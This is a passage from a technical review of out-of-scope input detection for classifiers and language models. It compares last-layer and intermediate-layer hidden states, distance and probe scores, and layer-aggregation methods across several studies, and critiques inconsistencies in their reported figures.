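Most of these pairs are far out-of-scope tests, but a few are odd. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, so a classifier trained on one could handle the other. Another pair uses questions with 50 fine-grained labels and what appear to be the same questions with six coarse labels, which no detector could tell apart.

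At every layer, the researchers computed Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and data depth (the random-directions score of Colombo and colleagues). For a classifier trained on SST-2, the best layer depended on both the out-of-scope dataset and the score, and was rarely the last.

They also examined a BERT classifier trained on GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, and estimated how much each layer's Mahalanobis distance contributed to detection. The layers that helped most in detecting sentence pairs from an inference dataset were not the ones that helped most in detecting newsgroup posts. The last layer was not the most useful in either case. These results are a reason not to always use the last layer, but they don't show which layer to use instead.

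### Treating the layer scores as a path

If the best layer depends on out-of-scope inputs that nobody has seen yet, one option is to use every layer. The method in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* applies anomaly detection twice, first to the hidden states at each layer and then to the resulting list of scores. (A later section compares other ways to combine layers.)

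1. Choose a score $s$. For a new input $x$, compute $s_{\ell,y}(x)$ at every layer $\ell$ and for every in-scope class $y$. A 12-layer encoder with Banking77's 77 intents gives 924 numbers.
2. Compute the same scores for the in-scope training examples. For each class $y$, keep the scores of that class's own examples. Each example then has a path of $L$ numbers, one per layer.
3. For each class, fit a second anomaly detector $A_y$ to those paths, and use it to judge how unusual the new input's path is:
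$$a_y(x) = A_y\big(s_{1,y}(x),\ \ldots,\ s_{L,y}(x)\big).$$
4. Keep the lowest value, $S(x) = \min_y a_y(x)$, and reject the input if it exceeds the threshold.

The minimum over classes serves the same purpose as in Mahalanobis distance. Cosine similarity compares the input with all training examples regardless of class, so it produces a single path and needs no minimum. None of the steps uses out-of-scope examples.

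The most reliable second detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a layer and a cut-off value at random and splits the paths at that value. An unusual path ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. The researchers also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the area around a path is with the areas around its neighbours, and reused the three original scores on the paths.

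A second detector, such as an isolation forest, can detect unusual patterns of distances across layers that an average misses. Suppose parcel-tracking requests typically have distances of about 2, 3 and 7 at three successive layers, and a new request has distances of 7, 3 and 2. Its mean, median, minimum and maximum are all typical, but no in-scope request has distances in that order.

The results fit this. Averaging Mahalanobis distances over the layers gave an AUROC of 0.74, and an isolation forest on the same distances gave 0.94. Differences in scale may also explain part of the gap, since a layer with large distances dominates a plain average.

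The extra computation is small, about 1.1 milliseconds per input for the isolation forest. Storage is a larger burden because the operator has to keep a fitted score for each layer, which for Mahalanobis distance means keeping covariance matrices for all layers instead of one.

### The averages and the breakdown by score

Averaged over all encoders, dataset pairs and scores, the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.84, barely above the 0.83 from softmax confidence. Using the logits as the vector gave 0.75. Isolation-forest aggregation reached 0.92 and cut FPR@95 from 42% to 21%. Results varied a lot between settings, with standard deviations of 0.17 for the last layer and 0.13 for the isolation forest.

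The three scores differ widely, which these averages don't show. The table gives the AUROC for each score. Its last column is for an "oracle" that uses the test results to pick the best single layer.

| Score | Last layer | Isolation forest | Best aggregation | Best single layer (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
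| Data depth | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The isolation forest improved on the last layer by 0.02 with Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity, and by 0.23 with data depth. Data depth, which did badly at the last layer, therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the gain in the overall average.

Data depth can do well at the last layer. Colombo and colleagues measured an average of 0.93 for it there, across four in-scope datasets and three encoders, compared with 0.66 in MILTOOD-C's results. One possible reason for the gap is the direction of the score. Depth is high for typical inputs, whereas distance is low. MILTOOD-C's formulas take the minimum over classes without changing the sign of data depth, so they select the class that the input fits worst. An ordinary parcel-tracking request would then be scored by how poorly it matches the refund requests. Colombo and colleagues instead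 measured depth within the class that the classifier predicted. If the MILTOOD-C code follows its formulas, the figure of 0.66 reflects the use of the minimum more than it reflects the last layer.

The 0.99 for cosine similarity also calls for caution. It comes from using data depth as the second detector, while the isolation forest reached only 0.94 with the same scores. The paper defines the reference set as the scores of each training example against the whole training set, including that example. Every training example would then match itself perfectly at every layer, and the reference paths would all be identical. The code presumably avoids this, but how it does so matters for a result this close to perfect. When the researchers used cosine similarity in both stages, they reported an AUROC of 1.00 with no variation in French, Spanish and German.

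Two further problems affect the last-layer column.

- The last-layer figures match the averages for English alone, and the tables for the other three languages have no last-layer rows. The comparison may therefore set English results against results for all four languages. In English alone, the isolation forest reached 0.95, 0.94 and 0.89 for the three scores, so the gains hardly change. Softmax confidence, however, rises from 0.83 to 0.86, which puts it slightly ahead of the average last-layer detector.
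- A separate table lists results for nine English in-scope datasets. Its last-layer values for Mahalanobis distance average about 0.80, not 0.92, and the corresponding isolation-forest values average 0.93. Banking77 is missing from that table, but even a perfect score on it would raise the last-layer average only to 0.82.

The gain from aggregating Mahalanobis distances is either 0.02 or about 0.13, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Other experiments make the smaller figure more plausible.

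### Strong results from the last layer

Colombo and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance at the last layer, over 1,440 combinations of datasets, encoders, random seeds and training checkpoints. They also tested averaging the hidden states from all layers before scoring, which improved detection with data depth but worsened it with Mahalanobis distance.

| Vector used | Mahalanobis distance | Data depth |
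|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| All layers, joined end to end | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Logits | 0.72 | 0.82 |

They suggest that the averaged states no longer follow the normal distribution that Mahalanobis distance assumes, while data depth makes no such assumption. The same change of layers raised one detector's AUROC by 0.04 and lowered the other's by 0.13, so testing only one score would have been misleading about the other.

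The results also depended on the in-scope dataset. The comparison below is between Mahalanobis distance at the last layer and data depth on the average of all layers.

| In-scope dataset | Classes | Mahalanobis, last layer | Data depth, all layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions by type) | 6 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
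| SST-2 film reviews | 2 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The last layer was weakest for the two sentiment classifiers, which have only two classes, and hard to improve on for the others. The RoBERTa-large curve in *VI-OOD* comes from SST-2, so it probably shows the last layer in an unfavourable case. With four datasets, one can't tell whether the number of classes is responsible or something else about film reviews. (A later section discusses why training on class labels might remove the signal.)

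The length of fine-tuning also affects how well the last layer appears to perform. Colombo and colleagues tested checkpoints between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. Longer training made detection worse for every method and encoder they tried, except for Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa. FPR@95 worsened more than AUROC. The loss on held-out in-scope data did not rise, so someone monitoring only that loss would not have noticed the problem. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about the last layer, even with the same data and score, if they fine-tuned for different lengths of time.

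Podolskiy and colleagues provide the most relevant figures for requests to a digital assistant. They tested fine-tuned encoders on three sets of real user intents, applying Mahalanobis distance to the encoder's final representation, but did not compare layers. On CLINC150, which has its own out-of-scope queries, RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.984 and an FPR@95 of 6.8% with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.971 and 11.6% with softmax confidence. On ROSTD, another set of assistant requests, the AUROC was 0.998 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.993 with softmax confidence. Using a better layer could therefore raise the Mahalanobis AUROC by at most 0.016 on CLINC150 and 0.002 on ROSTD.

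Most of the remaining errors in their tests came from labelling mistakes and out-of-scope requests that closely resembled in-scope ones. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message". Results on SNIPS, their third dataset, dropped when one of two closely related intents was in scope and the other was not. A better layer would help most in these cases, but the experiments didn't compare layers, so they can't show whether one exists.

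MILTOOD-C's result for CLINC150 is very different, with an AUROC of only 0.77 for Mahalanobis distance at the last layer. The two tests may use different out-of-scope inputs, but the covariance estimates are also a likely cause. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* defines a separate covariance matrix for each class, and CLINC150's roughly 100 training queries per intent are too few to estimate one reliably. The shared matrix of Podolskiy and colleagues draws on all 15,000 queries. Isolation-forest aggregation raised MILTOOD-C's AUROC to 0.90, an apparently large benefit from using other layers, but still well below what the final representation achieved with a better-estimated covariance.

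### The share due to the layer

The oracle comes closest to isolating the effect of the layer, because it changes only the layer and keeps the score the same. In the main MILTOOD-C results, moving from the last layer to the best one gained 0.03 with Mahalanobis distance, 0.05 with cosine similarity and 0.24 with data depth. These gains are upper limits, because the oracle picks the layer with the highest test result for each pair. Some of its advantage is therefore luck, and an operator who has to choose a layer beforehand would gain less.

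Changing the score at the last layer had a larger effect than changing the layer while keeping a good score. Replacing data depth with Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raised AUROC by 0.26 in the MILTOOD-C results, but by only 0.01 in the results of Colombo and colleagues. For fine-tuned encoders, choosing a better layer probably adds a few hundredths of AUROC on average to a well-fitted distance score. The gain can be larger for two-class sentiment classifiers and close to zero for intent classifiers like those of Podolskiy and colleagues. A few hundredths can still matter in practice. In the main results, isolation-forest aggregation lowered FPR@95 from 25% to 19% with Mahalanobis distance and from 22% to 12% with cosine similarity.

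Almost all of this evidence concerns far out-of-scope inputs. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* includes an image experiment in its appendix which suggests that near out-of-scope inputs may behave differently. The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on small photographs, apparently those of CIFAR-100, and reported that the last layer was usually the most useful. But with Mahalanobis distance, an isolation forest over all layers beat the last layer on nine of ten out-of-scope image sets, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. The exception was CIFAR-10, whose photographs closely resemble the in-scope ones. On that set, the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for the isolation forest.

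## Layer-by-layer results in frozen generative models

An operator who builds the shop assistant on a general-purpose language model usually leaves the model's weights alone, so the last hidden layer is still trained to predict the next token. An earlier layer might represent what the customer wants more clearly. Li and colleagues make the most direct case for this. They kept seven open models frozen and chose each detector's layer using development data.

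### A probe at a selected layer against standard detectors

For their main comparison, they fitted a logistic probe and a mean-difference score at every layer of Llama 2 7B and kept the best layer for each. They compared these with Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity on the last hidden layer, and with softmax confidence and the energy score on the output. The table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets.

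| Detector | SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 banking | CLINC150 travel | Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, selected layer | 1.000 (0.0%) | 0.986 (0.0%) | 1.000 (0.0%) | 1.000 (0.0%) | 0.958 (18.2%) |
| Mean difference, selected layer | 0.997 (2.8%) | 0.977 (2.6%) | 0.804 (58.0%) | 0.809 (65.9%) | 0.700 (80.6%) |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.999 (0.5%) | 1.000 (0.2%) | 0.799 (96.3%) | 0.861 (74.5%) | 0.671 (82.6%) |
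| Cosine similarity, last layer | 0.996 (2.8%) | 0.866 (70.3%) | 0.534 (95.7%) | 0.636 (96.5%) | 0.418 (99.7%) |
| Softmax confidence | 0.636 (93.7%) | 0.799 (66.8%) | 0.890 (50.0%) | 0.912 (41.0%) | 0.468 (97.0%) |
| Energy score | 0.560 (98.1%) | 0.707 (69.8%) | 0.887 (56.0%) | 0.920 (48.5%) | 0.418 (99.7%) |

The logistic probe has the lowest FPR@95 in every column and the highest AUROC in four of the five. Its advantage is largest on requests to an assistant. To catch 95% of unsupported requests, a travel service would reject three quarters of legitimate requests with Mahalanobis distance and none with the probe. On Banking77, AUROC is 0.958 for the probe, 0.671 for Mahalanobis distance, and worse than chance for the other three baselines.

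On newsgroup posts, Mahalanobis distance has a higher AUROC than the probe (0.9997 against 0.986). The probe's FPR@95 is still zero there, because it ranks about 95% of the out-of-scope inputs above every in-scope post and loses AUROC only on the rest. On film reviews, the two AUROCs differ by 0.001. For far inputs, then, a distance score on the last hidden layer did about as well as the probe, without using out-of-scope examples for fitting.

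### Separating the layer from the supervision

The probe's lead over the baselines could come from its out-of-scope training examples as well as from its layer. The mean-difference score has both advantages but does far worse. It barely beats last-layer Mahalanobis distance on CLINC150's banking queries (0.804 against 0.799) and falls below it on the travel queries (0.809 against 0.861). Softmax confidence scores higher on both, at 0.890 and 0.912, without using a hidden layer or out-of-scope examples. So a selected layer and some supervision are not enough to produce the probe's lead on these two domains. The probe's success also depends on weighting thousands of coordinates separately, which a probe at the last layer could do too.

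Li and colleagues fitted logistic probes at every layer in order to choose one, but they don't report the last-layer probe's result, which is the obvious control, or a curve of AUROC by layer. The published figures therefore don't show how much of the gain over the distance scores comes from the choice of layer. If the last-layer probe also scored 1.00 on CLINC150, supervision and the scoring formula would explain the whole gain, whereas a score of 0.85 would mean that the layer matters a great deal.

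Another experiment in the paper offers a partial substitute, because it applies several scores at the selected layer (a later section covers it fully). Mahalanobis distance scored 0.99 there with travel queries in scope and banking queries out of scope, 0.70 on Banking77 and 1.00 on film reviews. Compared with the last-layer figures in the table, changing only the layer raised the scores by 0.13, 0.03 and almost nothing, respectively.

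These gains are reliable only if the two experiments match, and there are signs that they don't. For newsgroup posts, the second experiment is the sentence-pair test described earlier, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.84 and the logistic probe 0.75, against 0.9997 and 0.986 in the main comparison. The out-of-scope inputs in the main comparison are not named, but they were probably easier to detect, perhaps the same kind of short questions that the probe had trained on. On Banking77, the probe's score drops from 0.958 in the main comparison to 0.45 in the second experiment, slightly worse than chance. The paper doesn't explain the drop, and it describes the probe as having unsupported banking queries to learn from in both experiments.

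Some of the baseline figures also look unreliable. On Banking77, cosine similarity and the energy score agree to four decimal places on both metrics, although one uses hidden states and the other uses logits, so one pair of values is probably a copying error. On the travel queries, the FPR@95 values of all four baselines are multiples of 0.5%, which fits a test set of 200 in-scope queries. The mean-difference score's 65.93% doesn't fit 200 queries, even as an average over five seeds. Li and colleagues may therefore have tested the baselines and their own detectors on different queries, although they describe the splits as identical.

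### The selected layer in larger models

Li and colleagues also ran the logistic probe on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested three boundaries: film reviews against short questions, supported against unsupported banking intents, and newsgroup posts against the inference dataset. For each, they recorded the selected layer's relative depth (its number divided by the total number of layers). They call this depth "qualitatively stable" across the three sizes for a given boundary, but they give the values only as points in a plot. AUROC generally rose with model size.

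They take the result as support for the view that the evidence need not be concentrated at the last layer. This support is weak because some layer always scores best. If a model had 32 equally good layers, chance alone would put the best score outside the last layer 31 times in 32. Ties can also affect the result. When several layers separate the development data perfectly, the selected layer depends on how the software breaks ties, and common routines return the earliest. Ties could also make the selected depth look stable across model sizes. A plot of AUROC at every layer would show whether the selected layer scores clearly higher than the others or about the same as all the layers after it.

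### Strong last-layer results from LLaMA

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, that the last hidden layer works very well for far inputs. They tested frozen LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's state from that layer. They call it the "penultimate layer" because they count the output head as a layer.

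Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity both reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size when film reviews or newsgroup posts were in scope and datasets for other tasks were out of scope. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-scope inputs, both accepted less than 1% of out-of-scope inputs. A better layer could raise these AUROCs by at most 0.01.

To test near out-of-scope inputs, which resemble in-scope ones, Liu and colleagues took one CLINC150 domain at a time and treated half of its intents as out of scope. For example, a request to make a transfer might be in scope while a question about an account balance is out of scope. The table gives last-layer AUROC.

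| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, frozen | 0.896 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA 13B, frozen | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA 30B, frozen | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| LLaMA 65B, frozen | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.976 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Detection has much less room to improve at 65B than at 7B. With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope travel queries, cosine similarity let through 74% of out-of-scope queries at 7B and 8% at 65B. If this pattern holds for other models, operators of larger models would gain less from switching layers than experiments at 7B suggest.

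Fine-tuning the 7B model brought it to about the level of the frozen 65B model at the same layer. Liu and colleagues trained the model to generate the name of the intent, using only in-scope examples. They found that detection held up better this way than when they trained with an added classification layer. With one training example per class, cosine similarity still scored 0.991 on newsgroup posts and 0.905 on banking queries. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5 because it needs a covariance estimate, and a single example has no spread around its own mean.

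Liu and colleagues credit the success of cosine similarity to the way LLaMA spreads out its sentence vectors. In the last layer of LLaMA 7B, the average cosine similarity between two sentences was 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, whose vectors all point in nearly the same direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because frozen RoBERTa-large also reached an AUROC of 0.998 with cosine similarity on newsgroup posts. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, and tiny differences in angle can be enough to rank them. RoBERTa-large did do worse than LLaMA on film reviews, scoring 0.919 against 0.990.

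The largest conflict is between these results and the baselines in SCOPE. Cosine similarity on CLINC150's banking domain scored 0.891 for Liu and colleagues and 0.534 for Li and colleagues, and on newsgroup posts it scored 0.998 and 0.866. The difference in models is unlikely to explain the gap. Li and colleagues used Llama 2 7B rather than the original LLaMA 7B, but when Liu and colleagues tried Llama 2 7B on film reviews, it did slightly better than the original.

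The prompt may explain more. Liu and colleagues describe wrapping each input in a short template that ends with a cue for the model's output, so the last token is the same for every request and the model has to use that token's state to prepare an answer about the whole input. Li and colleagues describe no template. Without one, the last token of a customer's message could be a question mark, a full stop or the word "Monday", and cosine scores would partly reflect how messages end. This is a guess, since neither study tested the template's effect.

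Whatever the cause, two implementations of the same last-layer score give results that differ by 0.36, nearly three times the largest gain in SCOPE's results that could come from the choice of layer. A reported gain over the last layer may therefore only reflect a weak baseline. Numerical precision can also change results about as much as the choice of layer often does. Storing LLaMA 7B at 8 bits per weight lowered the result for Mahalanobis distance on film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955.

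### Transitions between layers in Gemma 2

A detector can also use how a representation changes from one layer to the next. Shaheen and Mendelson tried this on frozen Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, fitting their detector only on in-scope text.

They don't use the hidden states directly, because a single hidden state mixes many concepts in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from them. Training minimises

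$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the second term penalises the use of many features at once. People can often give a feature a label by looking at the texts that activate it, such as "terms related to business acquisitions". Shaheen and Mendelson took ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features for each layer. The detector works as follows.

1. Encode every token's hidden state at every layer and average the feature strengths over the tokens.
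2. Discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest of the rest. From here on, only the identity of the ten matters.
3. In the in-scope examples, count how often feature $i$ at layer $\ell-1$ occurs together with feature $j$ at layer $\ell$. Call this count $n_{ij}$, and let $n_i$ be its sum over all $j$. The estimated probability of the transition at that step is
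$$q_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+\alpha D},$$
where $D$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero.
4. For a new request, average $-\log q_{ij}$ over the 100 pairs at each step between layers, then over all the steps. A high score suggests an out-of-scope input.

In the shop's past requests, a feature for deliveries at one layer might often occur with a feature for order status at the next. The ibuprofen question would activate pairs of features that rarely or never occurred together in those requests, so its score would be high.

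Shaheen and Mendelson also measured how much in-scope texts have in common at each layer. For each pair of texts, they divided the number of shared features by the number that appear in either text. If two texts have ten features each and share five, their agreement is 5/15, or 0.33. Average agreement was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, where the features became more specific to each text. They call layers 6 to 18 of the 2B model the "semantic trunk".

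This measurement involves only in-scope texts, so it does not show that middle layers detect out-of-scope inputs best. A feature that is active in all news articles raises the agreement among business articles without helping to distinguish them from sport articles. Shaheen and Mendelson acknowledge this gap and then test how specific the features are.

For that test, they listed every feature seen in in-scope text and scored new inputs by their overlap with the list. They then did the same for pairs of features at adjacent layers and for triples over three layers. Averaged over 12 pairs of in-scope and out-of-scope data, AUROC was 0.84 for single features, 0.92 for pairs and 0.91 for triples. FPR@95 was high for all three, at 45%, 39% and 41% respectively.

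The increase from 0.84 to 0.92 suggests that transitions between layers carry extra information, but pairs of features could be more informative than single features even within one layer. For example, a request for medicine to be delivered might activate a delivery feature and a health-product feature that both occur in the shop's past requests, but never together. Scoring pairs from the same layer would show how much of the gain comes from pairing features across layers.

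The table gives the main results, as AUROC, for the transition detector and a likelihood-ratio score. The likelihood-ratio score (covered in a later section) compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. In the first four rows, newsgroup posts are in scope. The AG News row averages four tests, each with one news category in scope.

| Out-of-scope inputs or dataset | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
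|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews (far) | 0.978 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| MNLI sentence pairs (far) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| RTE sentence pairs (far) | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| IMDB film reviews (far) | 0.917 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| AG News (near) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD (near) | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS (near) | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
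| CLINC150 (near) | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The likelihood ratio, which uses only output probabilities, has the higher AUROC in every row except AG News, where the transition detector scores much higher without any fine-tuning of the language model. Choosing a different layer would not fix many of the transition detector's worst mistakes on AG News, because they involve articles that could belong to either category, such as a report on a technology company's quarterly earnings filed under science and technology.

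The larger model did worse on three of the four near datasets, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found for LLaMA. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor CLINC150 results to features too coarse for 150 narrow intents, so that requests with different intents activate much the same features. The last layer can do much better on the same data after fine-tuning with labelled intents. Podolskiy and colleagues reached 0.984 this way.

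The study also compared autoencoder features with raw hidden states, using a different sequence model to score both. On AG News, the 32 strongest coordinates of the raw hidden state gave 0.753, while the 32 strongest autoencoder features gave 0.906. The autoencoder therefore helps this particular method, but the comparison is a poor test of the hidden states themselves, because it records only which coordinates are strongest and discards their sizes and all the other coordinates, which a distance score would use. Shaheen and Mendelson report no distance score on Gemma's hidden states at any layer, so their results support combining layers more than they support any single layer.

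### The same probe at different depths in newer models

Researchers have compared layers, a control that SCOPE lacks, on tasks close to scope detection. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a request needs an external tool such as a search engine. As in scope detection, the answer depends on the request and is useful before the model generates anything. The paper trains probes on the middle layer, on the last layer and on all layers joined end to end. The table gives their AUROC on test data.

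| Model | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.936 |

The middle layer scores higher than the last layer in four models and lower in two, with an average lead of less than 0.002. Joining all the layers adds 0.02 to 0.03 over the better of the two. If probes for scope behave like this, a supervised probe at the last layer would have achieved most of the advantage that SCOPE reports for its selected layer. A search over all layers could find a somewhat larger gain, because the middle layer isn't necessarily the best one.

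Safety classifiers show similarly small differences. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports results for a probe at every layer of Qwen3 4B, each detecting harmful behaviour by agents. Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to each class, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was 79.0 at the last layer. The practical benefit of using layer 22 may be speed, since stopping there skips more than a third of the network. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a detector of unsafe queries scored between 0.956 and 0.958 whether it used the final layer alone or up to eight layers. Hallucination detection improved more, from 0.775 with the final layer to 0.799 with eight.

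The best layer depends on what the probe has to detect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) finds that probes on Llama 3.1 8B best detect false answers to one set of questions near block 14 of 32. *Structured but Silent* (2026) finds that the best layers in Qwen3 8B for three attributes of what a request requires are 20, 26 and 36, the last of which is the model's final layer.

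Such peaks can reflect a difference of very few requests. In a 32-layer model in the same study, the best layers were 7, 14 and 16, but the last layer also classified 96% to 99% of requests correctly. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/160, which suggests a validation set of 160 requests. If so, the best layers classified at most six more requests correctly than the last layer did.

For broad topics, separation may keep improving up to the final layer. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, passed scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 generative models and fitted a linear classifier to each pair of fields at every layer. Average accuracy rose towards the final layers, where most pairs became perfectly separable. Computer science versus electrical engineering was the usual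 exception. In the Mistral and Gemma models, accuracy could differ noticeably between neighbouring layers. The researchers attribute this in Gemma to its alternating layers, some of which attend only to nearby tokens and others to the whole text.

These accuracies may overstate how well a detector would work on new abstracts. Saglam and colleagues dropped two fields because any two groups become trivially separable when there are fewer examples than dimensions. That precaution makes sense if they measured accuracy on the same abstracts they used for fitting. If so, the rise in accuracy with depth shows that a separating boundary exists, but not how well it generalises.

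One test of specialised models points to an early layer instead. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, tested two versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned, one for eye medicine and one for mental health. The out-of-scope questions covered COVID-19 and other branches of medicine. At layers 7, 15 and 22, they switched off the most active neurons a few at a time until the meaning of the model's answer changed. They expected this to take more neurons for in-scope questions. Combining the three layers worked best, but layer 7 alone came close.

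The experiments didn't test the last layers. The score measures how fragile an answer is when part of a layer is missing, not how well the layer's states separate two kinds of request. Computing the score also requires the model to generate an answer several times, so it can't be used to reject a request before the first answer.

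## Why the last hidden layers can lose or hide the signal

The last layers of a network may remove the evidence that a request is out of scope, or they may keep it in a form that a detector has trouble using. If the evidence is gone, the operator of the shop assistant has to use an earlier layer. If it is only hard to detect, a better scoring method at the last layer might work just as well.

### No later layer adds information about the request

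Let $Q$ be 1 if a request $X$ is out of scope and 0 if it is in scope, and let $H^{\ell}$ be the states of all its tokens after layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Q;H^{\ell})$ measures how far knowing $H^{\ell}$ reduces uncertainty about $Q$. Here it lies between 0 and 1 bit. A frozen model computes $H^{\ell+1}$ from $H^{\ell}$ and nothing else, so the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

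$$I(Q;X)\ \ge\ I(Q;H^{1})\ \ge\ \cdots\ \ge\ I(Q;H^{L}).$$

Two neighbouring terms are equal exactly when $Q$ and $H^{\ell}$ are independent given $H^{\ell+1}$.

The best AUROC that any detector could reach never rises with depth, provided the detector can use all the token states and compute any function of them. If a detector works on the states after layer 20, you can get identical scores from the states after layer 19 by running layer 20 on them and then applying the detector.

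Real detectors are much more limited, so measured AUROC can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose the shop assistant can track parcels and cancel subscriptions, but can't cancel parcels or track subscriptions. One coordinate of the hidden state is +1 for parcels and −1 for subscriptions, and another is +1 for tracking and −1 for cancelling. A request is in scope when the two signs match. If all four kinds of request are equally common, every weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If the next layer adds the product of the two as a third coordinate, a linear probe can separate the requests perfectly, even though the layer has added no information. PCA reconstruction error could separate them without the new coordinate, because the in-scope states all lie on one line.

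The inequality also counts any difference as information, however small. Two different requests will rarely produce exactly the same thousands of numbers, so complete loss is probably uncommon before rounding. But a difference is useful in practice only if it can be recovered from a few thousand examples, and it may be too small or too mixed with other variation for that. The distinction between lost and hidden evidence is therefore a matter of degree.

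### One token's state can still gain information

The inequality covers all the token states together. Most detectors use only one of them, and the state of the last token after layer $\ell+1$ depends on every token's state after layer $\ell$:

$$h_T^{\ell+1} = f\big(h_1^{\ell},\ldots,h_T^{\ell}\big).$$

So $I(Q;h_T^{\ell+1})$ can exceed $I(Q;h_T^{\ell})$, although neither can exceed the information in all the token states at its own layer.

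"Where is the parcel I ordered on Monday?" and "How much ibuprofen can I give a six-year-old?" both end in a question mark. Before the first layer, that token has the same vector in both requests because it comes from a lookup table, apart from any position information the model adds. Attention then brings in information about parcels or medicine from the earlier words, so separation at the last token can improve over many layers. It can then get worse as later layers change the vector for other purposes.

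A later layer can also make an average over tokens more informative. In the earlier example, in-scope tokens had the values +1 and −1 and out-of-scope tokens had 0, so both averages were 0. If a later layer squares that coordinate, the averages become 1 and 0.

### Training on class labels

An intent classifier is trained to maximise $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the correct label. Zhan and colleagues note that this essentially maximises the mutual information between the hidden state and the label, which biases the hidden state towards the in-scope classes. For example, knowing that a message is about medicine doesn't help a classifier distinguish tracking requests from refund requests, so training doesn't reward keeping that information.

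The gradient shows how narrow the training signal is. For a classifier with probabilities $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ and correct label $y$,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial h} = W^\top(p-e_y),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 in the position of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The entries of $p-e_y$ sum to zero, so with $K$ labels the gradient can point in at most $K-1$ independent directions at any moment of training. That is nine out of 768 for the ten-intent banking classifier of Zhang and colleagues, 149 for a classifier covering all of CLINC150, and one for a sentiment classifier. This may be part of why the last layer did worst on the two sentiment datasets in the results of Colombo and colleagues, but their experiments did not vary the number of classes on the same texts.

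The loss doesn't require the network to delete anything from the other directions either. Whether evidence survives there has to be measured, and Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, did so for an image classifier. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as out-of-distribution inputs. If $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per direction:

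$$(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^\top(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

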